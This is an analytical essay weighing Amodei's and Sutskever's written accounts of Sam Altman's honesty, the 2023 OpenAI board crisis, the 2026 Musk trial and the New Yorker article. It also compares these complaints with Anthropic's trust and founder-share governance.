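Sutskever gave his account in a deposition on 1 October 2025. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been discussing Altman with the board's independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote 52 pages about Altman and a separate memo about Brockman. Together, these are probably the seventy or so pages that The New Yorker described.

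Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said, "Termination."

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (May 2026) reported that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, however, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had made no plans because most of the board was friendly with Altman. He collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. If that is right, he wrote the memo to support a decision he had long favoured.

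Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. One memo begins with a list whose first item is "Lying", according to Techzine. In one section Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Altman had supposedly misreported the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive. In other sections Sutskever wrote that Altman had retaliated subtly against Murati after she criticised him, and had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour.

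Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew these things. He had heard the Y Combinator story from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had not asked Kwon about the safety review, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He had also written, based on what Murati told him, that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He said that checking with Brockman "didn't occur to me".

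The memo named many people, so the directors could easily have thought that many people were complaining, when most of the material had come through Murati. Sutskever suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether they had interviewed any. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati, Sutskever's main source, has since given first-hand evidence on the allegation about the safety board. In a video deposition played at the 2026 trial, she said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Kwon's testimony could help check her account. Murati also said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person"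 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Although she shared Sutskever's complaints, she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him.

### The notes and the memos compared

| | Amodei's notes | Sutskever's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Period | His years at OpenAI, 2016–2020 | Autumn 2023, with some episodes from before Amodei left |
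| Author's position | Senior executive with no seat on the board | Chief scientist and director |
| Purpose | Private record | To get Altman dismissed |
| Audience | Apparently only himself | The independent directors |
| Kind of evidence | Largely his own account of events, including conversations he took part in | Screenshots, Murati's reports and some events he experienced himself |
| Conclusion | "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" | Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" |

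Amodei was present at the confrontations he described, while Sutskever often relied on what Murati told him. As far as anyone knows, Amodei also was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote. But the screenshots in Sutskever's memos preserve people's exact words, which Amodei's notes of conversations may not. The notes are also not necessarily a fair sample of Altman's conduct, because someone who writes down the occasions when he feels misled will seldom record the promises his boss kept.

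Amodei's known complaints about Altman mostly concern broken assurances on safety and on who held power, while Sutskever also worried about the research. According to a book excerpt on Slashdot, by mid-2023 he doubted that OpenAI could keep up its technical progress towards AGI, or be trusted with AGI under Altman. At the trial he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

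### How independent the two men were

Sutskever's memo has a heading, "Pitting People Against Each Other", under which he listed "Daniela versus Mira", an example he got from Murati, and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". About the second, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had not taken a firm position.

Eddy asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for what Amodei wanted. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He said he did not know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they were "not fair" and that Altman should have "rejected them outright".

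Sutskever had clearly not adopted Amodei's grievances, since he thought Amodei was in the wrong. Their agreement about Altman therefore carries more weight than agreement between friends would. But their disagreement also means that the two collections cover some of the same quarrels, so their incidents cannot simply be added together. Altman had given each side an assurance in 2018, so either could later complain that he had failed to support them. Such complaints would be good evidence that Altman avoided choosing between the two sides, but weaker evidence that he lied to either.

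Altman's own explanation for complaints like these is that he avoided conflict. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that employees including Sutskever and Murati complained about his "conflict-averse management style". The explanation fits the dispute over Amodei's conditions very well, and it could account for what Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki. It fits the GPT-4 Turbo allegation badly. If Murati is right, Altman said the legal department had made a safety decision that it had not made. He may have done so to avoid an argument with her, but she would still have been wrong about whether the model needed a review.

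There is no public evidence that Sutskever had read Amodei's notes, but Amodei's complaints could have reached the board in other ways. McCauley became a director in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), so she served through the Microsoft deal, the feud among the executives and Amodei's departure. Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, was on the board when she joined. Eddy also established that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, the funder linked to Karnofsky, though Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of this.

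These connections may have made the directors more willing to believe Sutskever, but nobody has shown that Amodei's complaints reached him through them. Sutskever said he had rarely spoken with Toner and McCauley in 2023 before they discussed Altman. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation, one of the most serious in the memo, cannot have come from Amodei, who had left long before OpenAI built the model. The two men's criticisms of Altman seem to have been partly independent, with separate grievances from different years and one dispute in common.

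### Five days in November

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had reasons besides the memos. As McCauley left one board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Toner testified that the firing had "no one single cause" but followed "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune reported.

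Altman testified that he was completely shocked and that the board would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." thezvi notes that Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

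Altman was chief executive again within five days. More than 700 employees and a number of investors had joined the campaign for his return. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman, later testifying that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. His reversal was not a retraction of the memos, and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that in court he stood by his part in the firing.

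Altman's allies described the board as rogue. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Altman told the court he had seen "a failure in governance" and come back to "a burning building", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

Sutskever's deposition partly supports them. He said the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced in board matters. He also recalled that in October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Brockman also supported removing her. During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI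 would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent.

Her answer must have appalled people whose jobs and shares were at stake, but it was coherent for a director whose duty was to the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he was sure the board did not face such circumstances. The board was entitled to dismiss Altman, so "coup" is a poor word for the firing, as it may have been for whatever he suspected the Amodeis of in 2020. But the board acted hastily and explained itself badly, and most of the staff seem to have decided they would rather keep Altman than the directors.

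### The board's approach to Amodei

The directors approached at least four people about replacing Altman as chief executive, including Amodei. The Information reported within days that they had raised a merger with Anthropic in an effort to persuade him. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch whom they also approached, took the job briefly.

Sutskever confirmed the talks in his deposition but did not know who had started them. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, and that a call with Anthropic's leaders followed. Dario and Daniela Amodei were both on the call. Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Drew pointed out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in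 charge of OpenAI.

Sutskever remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly called this false, saying she had not made the call happen and disputing that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. The Information's early report supports the idea that the board made the approach, but it does not settle what each director wanted. Minutes or messages from that weekend would settle that question.

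Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they were the two companies' agreements with investors. Microsoft's right to block a merger, which had so angered Amodei in 2019, could have been one of the obstacles, though nobody involved has said so.

The episode affects how far to trust each man. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, so he was evidently not trying to bring Amodei back when he wrote his memos. Amodei's position is more awkward because by November 2023 he stood to gain directly from Altman's removal. But he could not have written the notes in the hope of an offer that came three years after he left. He also did not take the job, and the obstacles that ended the talks came from his own company.

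### The review without a report

After Altman's return, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI released a short summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

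OpenAI never released a written report on the investigation. Techzine reports that six people involved in it thought it seemed designed to limit transparency, and that it closed without clear findings on Altman's integrity. According to thezvi's summary of The New Yorker, the inquiry focused on narrow claims about possible crimes. A chief executive can mislead his colleagues for years without committing a crime, so such an inquiry could clear Altman without addressing most of Sutskever's allegations.

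Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had been briefed orally on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

Another difficulty is the independence of the directors who oversaw the review. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But at the trial Molo presented texts from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's Satya Nadella discussed whom to put on a new board, with Taylor among the candidates. Altman said he had needed such reassurances about the board before he would return. The texts do not prove that Taylor was biased, but a director whom Altman had helped to choose was not an ideal person to supervise an inquiry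 into him.

The review was probably the best chance to check the memos, because its lawyers could have questioned Kwon, Lightcap and the others Sutskever had not asked. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers did so.

### Altman's candour at the 2026 trial

At the trial in May 2026, several former colleagues repeated their criticisms of Altman under oath. McCauley spoke of "a toxic culture of lying", and Toner described Altman's "habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to get his way, according to The Ringer (2026). Toner's description closely matches the Amodeis' account of 2020, in which Altman made an accusation of plotting and attributed it to an executive, who then denied it. Toner joined the board after the Amodeis left, so she was presumably describing other occasions.

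Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, then listed people who had called him dishonest, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Altman asked for specific testimony and said he was unaware of some of the allegations. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the old board. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

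When Molo raised the New Yorker article, OpenAI's lawyers objected and the judge agreed. The jury learned only that the article existed, according to *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026). Molo therefore could not use it to question Altman about what Amodei had written.

Musk's side called these witnesses or played their depositions, and some of them had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had a great deal to lose by damaging Altman, which makes him a more convincing critic than Amodei, who heads Anthropic.

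The verdict of 18 May did not settle whether any of them was right. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She was referring to the deadline, not to Altman's honesty. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

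## Publication in 2026, the replies and the question of a rival's interest

Altman had replied publicly to The New Yorker a month before he testified. At 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, four days after the article came out, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. That afternoon he published a blog post in which he called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted the post at length.

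He also apologised in general terms to the people he had hurt. He was "not proud of being conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for him and OpenAI, and he regretted how he had handled the conflict with the old board. He wrote that he often had "to arbitrate" bitter conflicts between well-meaning people he cared about.

Arbitration fairly describes Altman's position between Amodei and Brockman from 2018 to 2020, but not the Microsoft dispute, in which Amodei's complaint was about Altman himself. In the same post, Altman said he was proud of having refused to give Musk the control he wanted over OpenAI. He could turn down a powerful man when he cared enough about the outcome, so conflict aversion can't explain every assurance he failed to keep.

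In his apology, Altman conceded nothing about any episode in the notes. His answers about those episodes are still the ones he gave the magazine. Farrow and Marantz also asked him whether running an AI company requires unusual integrity. According to thezvi, he first answered that many businesses could have a huge impact on society, then sent a statement saying that the job does require unusual integrity and that he feels the responsibility every day.

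Kotova, in *"The ring of power pushes insanity." Altman responds to accusations of lying*, reported that Altman attributed the AI field's "Shakespearean dramas" to the ring of power. If he is right, Amodei may have seen plots and lies because he was in a struggle over AGI. But Altman was in the same struggle, so the theory gives as much reason to doubt Altman's own memory as Amodei's.

Several commentators focused on the link Altman drew between the article and the attack. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objected that he and other AI chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that he used some of those terms in the same post that called for calmer language. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* pointed out that he had raised billions largely through his rhetoric. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* reported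 two attacks on his home in about 48 hours. The violence was frightening, but it has no bearing on whether he misled Amodei in 2019.

OpenAI disputed specific points, such as the countries plan and Karnofsky's vote, and said little about Amodei. An employee who posts as roon objected to the impression that OpenAI had given up on safety. He wrote that its alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, was one of its largest research programmes.

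Amodei and Anthropic appear to have made no public comment on the notes. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to discuss the rivalry between their chief executives, according to Daily Sabah. Amodei may have kept quiet for several reasons, including the 2020 agreement not to disparage OpenAI and the caution lawyers usually advise before a share sale. He has apparently not said publicly when he wrote the notes, whether the magazine quoted them fairly or whether he wanted them published.

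### How readers judged the article

Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the reporting vindicated concerns he had raised for years. He asked readers whether they would want Altman alone to decide on the release of a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus thought Altman's record strengthened the case for outside review, though the same case would apply to any chief executive with that power, including Amodei. The programme notes for Lawfare's podcast, hosted by the law professor Kate Klonick, praised the article as a cohesive narrative "with receipts".

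thezvi found the article mostly fair, but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. He thought the magazine could have cut some of the incidents and had framed others as a gotcha. He is no defender of Altman, and answered the question in the headline with a flat no. However, he accepted Altman's account of the break with Musk over Musk's. He also wrote that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, to avoid both bias and the appearance of it. His complaint about the framing therefore deserves more weight than the same complaint from someone at OpenAI.

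Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disputed the magazine's account of how Altman left that firm. thezvi replied that Graham had misdescribed the article and had not contradicted it. NonZero Newsletter noted the article's "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. Anonymity is a weakness because readers cannot tell whether an unnamed critic works for Anthropic, owns shares in it or lost a job at OpenAI. Amodei's notes have an advantage in this respect, since readers know who wrote them and what he now stands to gain.

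A different objection is that Altman's character is the wrong subject. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argued that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and morals instead of regulating their companies. That is a good reason to look beyond the notes, but character also matters to regulation, at least while governments depend on what companies tell them. If an executive says that a model has passed a safety review, an official who cannot check has to decide whether to believe him.

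### Amodei's messages as head of Anthropic

Amodei had written about Altman's honesty again only weeks before the article, in a Slack post of 27 February 2026 about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. He apparently sent it to all of Anthropic's staff within hours of the announcement. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quoted him calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and "gaslighting". The siblings had reportedly used the word "gaslighting" about Altman before.

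The post became public on 4 March, and Amodei soon apologised. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he called it an unpolished Slack message rather than a considered memo, and said he had already apologised to contacts at the Defense Department. In public he referred to OpenAI only as another AI model provider. Neither TBPN Digest nor Fortune (2026) reports that he withdrew what he had written about Altman's honesty. He seems to have regretted the tone and the damage to relations with the government more than the accusation.

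*In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*, by Wingfield, Woo and colleagues, reported that the message derailed Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. Amodei probably believed what he wrote, since a chief executive attacking a competitor only for profit would be unlikely to have chosen that moment. But he was angry, and he had just lost a contract to Altman.

Amodei also had some grounds for complaint. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had publicly said OpenAI stood with Anthropic while he was privately negotiating with the Pentagon for the same contract. Altman presented it differently to his staff. AInauten's *Scoop*, a summary of an Axios report, covers Slack messages from 24 February to 2 March in which he said he had been trying to "save" Anthropic. He also complained that Amodei had spent years trying to undermine him. By early 2026, each man was repeating roughly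 what he had said about the other in 2020, which shows that both are consistent but doesn't independently corroborate either accusation.

#### "Evil"

Hagey wrote, in the article To Vima republished, that Amodei called Brockman's $25 million donation to a political committee supporting Donald Trump "evil". In the same months Amodei compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. According to 龙's account of Roose's article, he had also called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack. During the crisis on OpenAI's board in November 2023, an Anthropic communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked.

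The board was sounding Amodei out that week about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. A leaked message calling OpenAI evil would have made him look involved in the firing and enraged the employees he might have had to lead. The request was therefore ordinary corporate caution, and neither 龙 nor 量子位 reports whether he complied. Still, it shows one way Amodei's writing about Altman could disappear for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

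Amodei's dislike of Altman is well known at Anthropic. 凤凰网's translation of The Information's article reports that people there joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online nickname. The article also says he has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI.

#### The accusation in reverse

According to 龙, OpenAI staff privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry virtue signallers and as hypocrites who warn of AI's dangers while speeding up the race. 量子位 reports a similar view, that the siblings want power as much as anyone but are better at presenting that desire as concern for safety and morality.

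These critics work for a company that gains if people distrust Anthropic, so the objection about self-interest applies to them too. But their description matches complaints that colleagues made while Amodei was still at OpenAI, such as Achiam's objection in 2018 to making him chief ethics officer. The older complaints are better evidence, for the same reason that a note Amodei wrote in 2019 is better evidence than his Slack post. If Brockman kept a private file on Amodei in those years, it would be useful to read alongside the notes.

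### What a competitor stood to gain

When The New Yorker published, investors valued both companies at more than $300 billion and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with American regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Daily Sabah reported that each wanted to list first, partly to influence how investors valued the two companies and partly to make its chief executive the leading voice on AI. OpenAI was telling investors that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars.

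Anthropic's managers describe their brand strategy as being the "healthy alternative" to other AI companies, and Amodei has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. A long article questioning Altman's honesty, published in a respected magazine, supports that strategy better than an advertisement could. Anthropic benefits from the article whether or not anyone there helped the reporters.

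Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to look for confirmation of what he wrote, but it can't show that any of it is false. It matters much less where other evidence exists. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms that Microsoft had an effective veto over mergers, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all admit the pact under which Altman would resign. The objection is strongest for private conversations and for broad judgements, such as the line about the problem being "Sam himself".

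#### How the reporters treated a rival's papers

Farrow and Marantz were open about the conflict of interest. Their article describes Anthropic as one of OpenAI's chief rivals directly after the passage on the accusation of plotting, and Farrow called Amodei "this now competitor" when he retold the story to WNYC Studios.

The reporters had already dealt with material from rivals when they looked into allegations about Altman's private life, which they could not corroborate. Farrow said he had received close to a dozen calls about the allegations from government officials, investment firms and competitors, and that Musk had paid some of the intermediaries passing dossiers around. He thought these poorly supported or false stories had obscured the better-founded criticism of Altman's honesty.

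The reporters based that criticism on how many people agreed with it, writing that most of those they interviewed shared Amodei's and Sutskever's judgement that Altman had a relentless will to power. A hundred interviews make it unlikely that Amodei invented Altman's reputation, but they are weaker evidence about a particular conversation in 2019, because most of the people interviewed were not there. In the WNYC Studios interview, the reporters did not explain how they obtained the notes or establish when Amodei wrote them.

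The magazine also had a commercial interest, which its editor, David Remnick, raised in the same interview. Its owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI over the use of Condé Nast publications. If the deal affected the article at all, it should have made the magazine gentler with Altman.

### How much weight private notes can bear

If Amodei said today that he had distrusted Altman since 2018, he might be reading his present opinion back into the past without noticing. A page he wrote in 2018 cannot be distorted by hindsight in this way. It might even embarrass him, for example by showing that he trusted Altman at a time when he now says he did not.

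The advantage depends on proving the date. Amodei's email of December 2017 went to several executives, so other people should have had dated copies. A private file is harder to date. If Amodei kept the notes on the offline computer he used for memos, no outside service would have stored earlier versions, and the file dates would depend on that machine's clock. Nobody has accused him of altering the notes, but outsiders have no obvious way to check.

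Even a reliably dated note can be one-sided. Amodei knew his own side of each quarrel best, and he did not know what Microsoft had told Altman or what Brockman had asked for in private. Once he had decided that Altman misled people, he was also more likely to notice further examples and to read an ambiguous remark as another lie.

#### Three rounds of selection

Amodei chose what to write down, someone or chance determined which pages the reporters saw, and the reporters chose what to quote.

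Suppose Altman gave Amodei a hundred assurances over two years and broke ten. Amodei writes down eight of the broken ones and none of the ninety Altman kept. A reporter receives pages describing four of the eight and has room for two, so the public reads about two broken assurances and no kept ones. If Altman had broken sixty, the public might have read about the same two.

Extracts can therefore help establish that something happened, but they are nearly useless for working out how often. This is a problem for the article's main argument, which relies on a pattern. The complete notes would at least give a minimum number of incidents. It also helps that Sutskever and Murati described similar behaviour in later years, although they too mostly reported occasions when something had gone wrong.

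#### Four words about a meeting

The account of the plotting accusation in early 2020 shows how much can depend on what the magazine chose to quote. In the passage thezvi reproduced, the magazine attributes most of the scene to the notes but quotes only four words from them. According to the passage, Altman had it on "good authority" that the siblings were plotting a coup, and Daniela "lost it". Amodei may have been writing down Altman's own phrase when he wrote "good authority", in which case only "lost it" is quoted in Amodei's own words.

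Amodei recorded the accusation and the executive's denial. To judge whether Altman had any grounds for the accusation, a reader would also need to know what the siblings had been telling colleagues about Altman in the preceding weeks. Amodei had little reason to put that in a file about Altman's conduct. If he did mention it elsewhere, the reporters may not have seen it or may have left it out.

The word "coup" may be the reporters' own. On the radio, Farrow instead said that Altman had accused the siblings of being "overly political and working against him", which is close to the "political behavior" in Altman's own version. Farrow was speaking off the cuff and referred listeners to the article for the exact reporting, but his paraphrase gives Altman's version some support.

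Farrow also attributed the account of Altman's retraction to "someone there", while the article cites a person briefed on the exchange. The same person could fit both descriptions, but an account from someone in the room is much stronger evidence than a secondhand one.

The note is good evidence that Altman made an accusation and that the executive denied being his source, but poor evidence of how serious the accusation was.

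#### Motives at the time and motives since

Amodei's reasons for thinking badly of Altman changed over the years, and each could have distorted a different part of the evidence.

| Motive | When he had it | What it could have distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at Altman, and a wish for more authority | His years at OpenAI | Which events he wrote down and how harshly he described them |
| A need for leverage over his terms or his exit | Late 2020 | Notes from his last months |
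| Competition with OpenAI | From 2021 | Any decision by him or his allies to pass on the notes, and what he has said about Altman since |
| A coming sale of Anthropic's shares | 2026 | The timing of any such decision |

Anthropic was not founded until 2021, so Amodei could not have written a note in June 2019 to help it. Critics who dismiss the notes because he runs Anthropic are therefore citing the wrong motive. A stronger objection is that in 2019 he was already quarrelling with Brockman, resented how little credit he got and wanted a promotion. Proving when he wrote the notes would not answer this objection, because he had those motives when he chose what to record.

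The published accounts do not identify who gave the notes to the magazine. If Amodei or someone acting for Anthropic did, a competitor of OpenAI may have chosen which pages the reporters read. If the source was a former colleague who had kept copies for years, competition had less to do with the disclosure, though that person may also have had a grievance.

Releasing all the notes, along with any surviving evidence of their dates, would answer much of this. Readers could then see whether Amodei ever recorded Altman keeping a promise that was hard to keep. Even a few such entries would make the rest easier to believe.

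## How Anthropic's own governance compares with the complaints

If Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because its safety promises depended on one leader they did not trust, one would expect them to have built a company that depends less on its leader. Anthropic's governance rules are therefore evidence of what they had concluded, though the early rules are better evidence than the later ones. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, but it designed a special voting share for its founders in 2026, while preparing to sell stock at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

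In 2024 Amodei told TIME that watching OpenAI's board crisis had made him feel that Anthropic's structure was the right approach. He thought "all these checks and balances" made such a crisis much less likely. A company can avoid one by catching a bad chief executive early or by making any chief executive harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's rules do some of both.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

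Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors decide how to strike that balance, so it matters a great deal who they are, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of them.

The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It gained this power in stages. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. By October 2026 they were entitled to pick four of seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich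 mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and hold no stock in Anthropic. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. A fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger known as thezvi, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

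Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which Daniela Amodei's husband co-founded. A chair with no such connection would have been easier to defend, especially since OpenAI colleagues already saw the Amodeis as an inner circle, but the connection doesn't prove partiality.

In July, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's share filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz had reported a few days earlier that the trust could block important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trustees can then try to stop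 those actions through the directors they elected.

If Amodei wanted to hand a powerful model to a foreign government, much as Brockman once proposed, the trustees would get notice and could object, but they could not forbid the transfer. They could urge their four directors to vote against it and replace any who refused. The new majority could then overrule Amodei or dismiss him. This is an improvement on 2017, when Amodei's best way to oppose the countries plan was the threat of resignations. But the process is slow, and it works only if the trustees, several of whom have demanding jobs elsewhere, learn what they need to know from the company they are checking.

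### A chief executive who is hard to check

The trust is Anthropic's main answer to the complaint that nobody could check Altman. In October 2026 the company added a second centre of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five kinds of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
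| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' company belongs to the seven people who resigned from OpenAI together in December 2020. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing their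 say in the controlling vote.

The founders lose control if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow down any outsider trying to take it over.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders wanted protection from outside shareholders. In the filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This protection may be a good answer to investors who want faster profits, but it does nothing about a leader who misleads colleagues, which was the founders' own complaint at OpenAI. It also requires outsiders to trust the founders in a way that Amodei was no longer willing to trust Altman.

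The founders cannot use their share to remove the trust's directors, so it does not by itself protect Amodei from dismissal. But the trust has not always had its majority in practice. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have been a conflict of interest, but on a contract or a release date, Amodei and two allies could have tied the vote, and he could then have decided it.

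His sister is also Anthropic's president and chairs its board. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee, and it has used this exemption to put her on the committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Amodei's brother-in-law sat on OpenAI's board while Amodei was quarrelling with Altman, so he knows how useful a relative in such a position can be and how the arrangement looks to others.

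#### Who can change the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can change the trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the trust, its failsafe provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter it without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, before the founders had their special share, Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* the objection that Anthropic was about to sell "a safety mission Wall Street can veto".

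The October filing seems to have moved much of that power to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together. If so, employees' limited voting rights presumably cover changes to the trust. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that employees lose this voting stock if they go to work for a rival, so staff who left in protest to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, would lose their vote.

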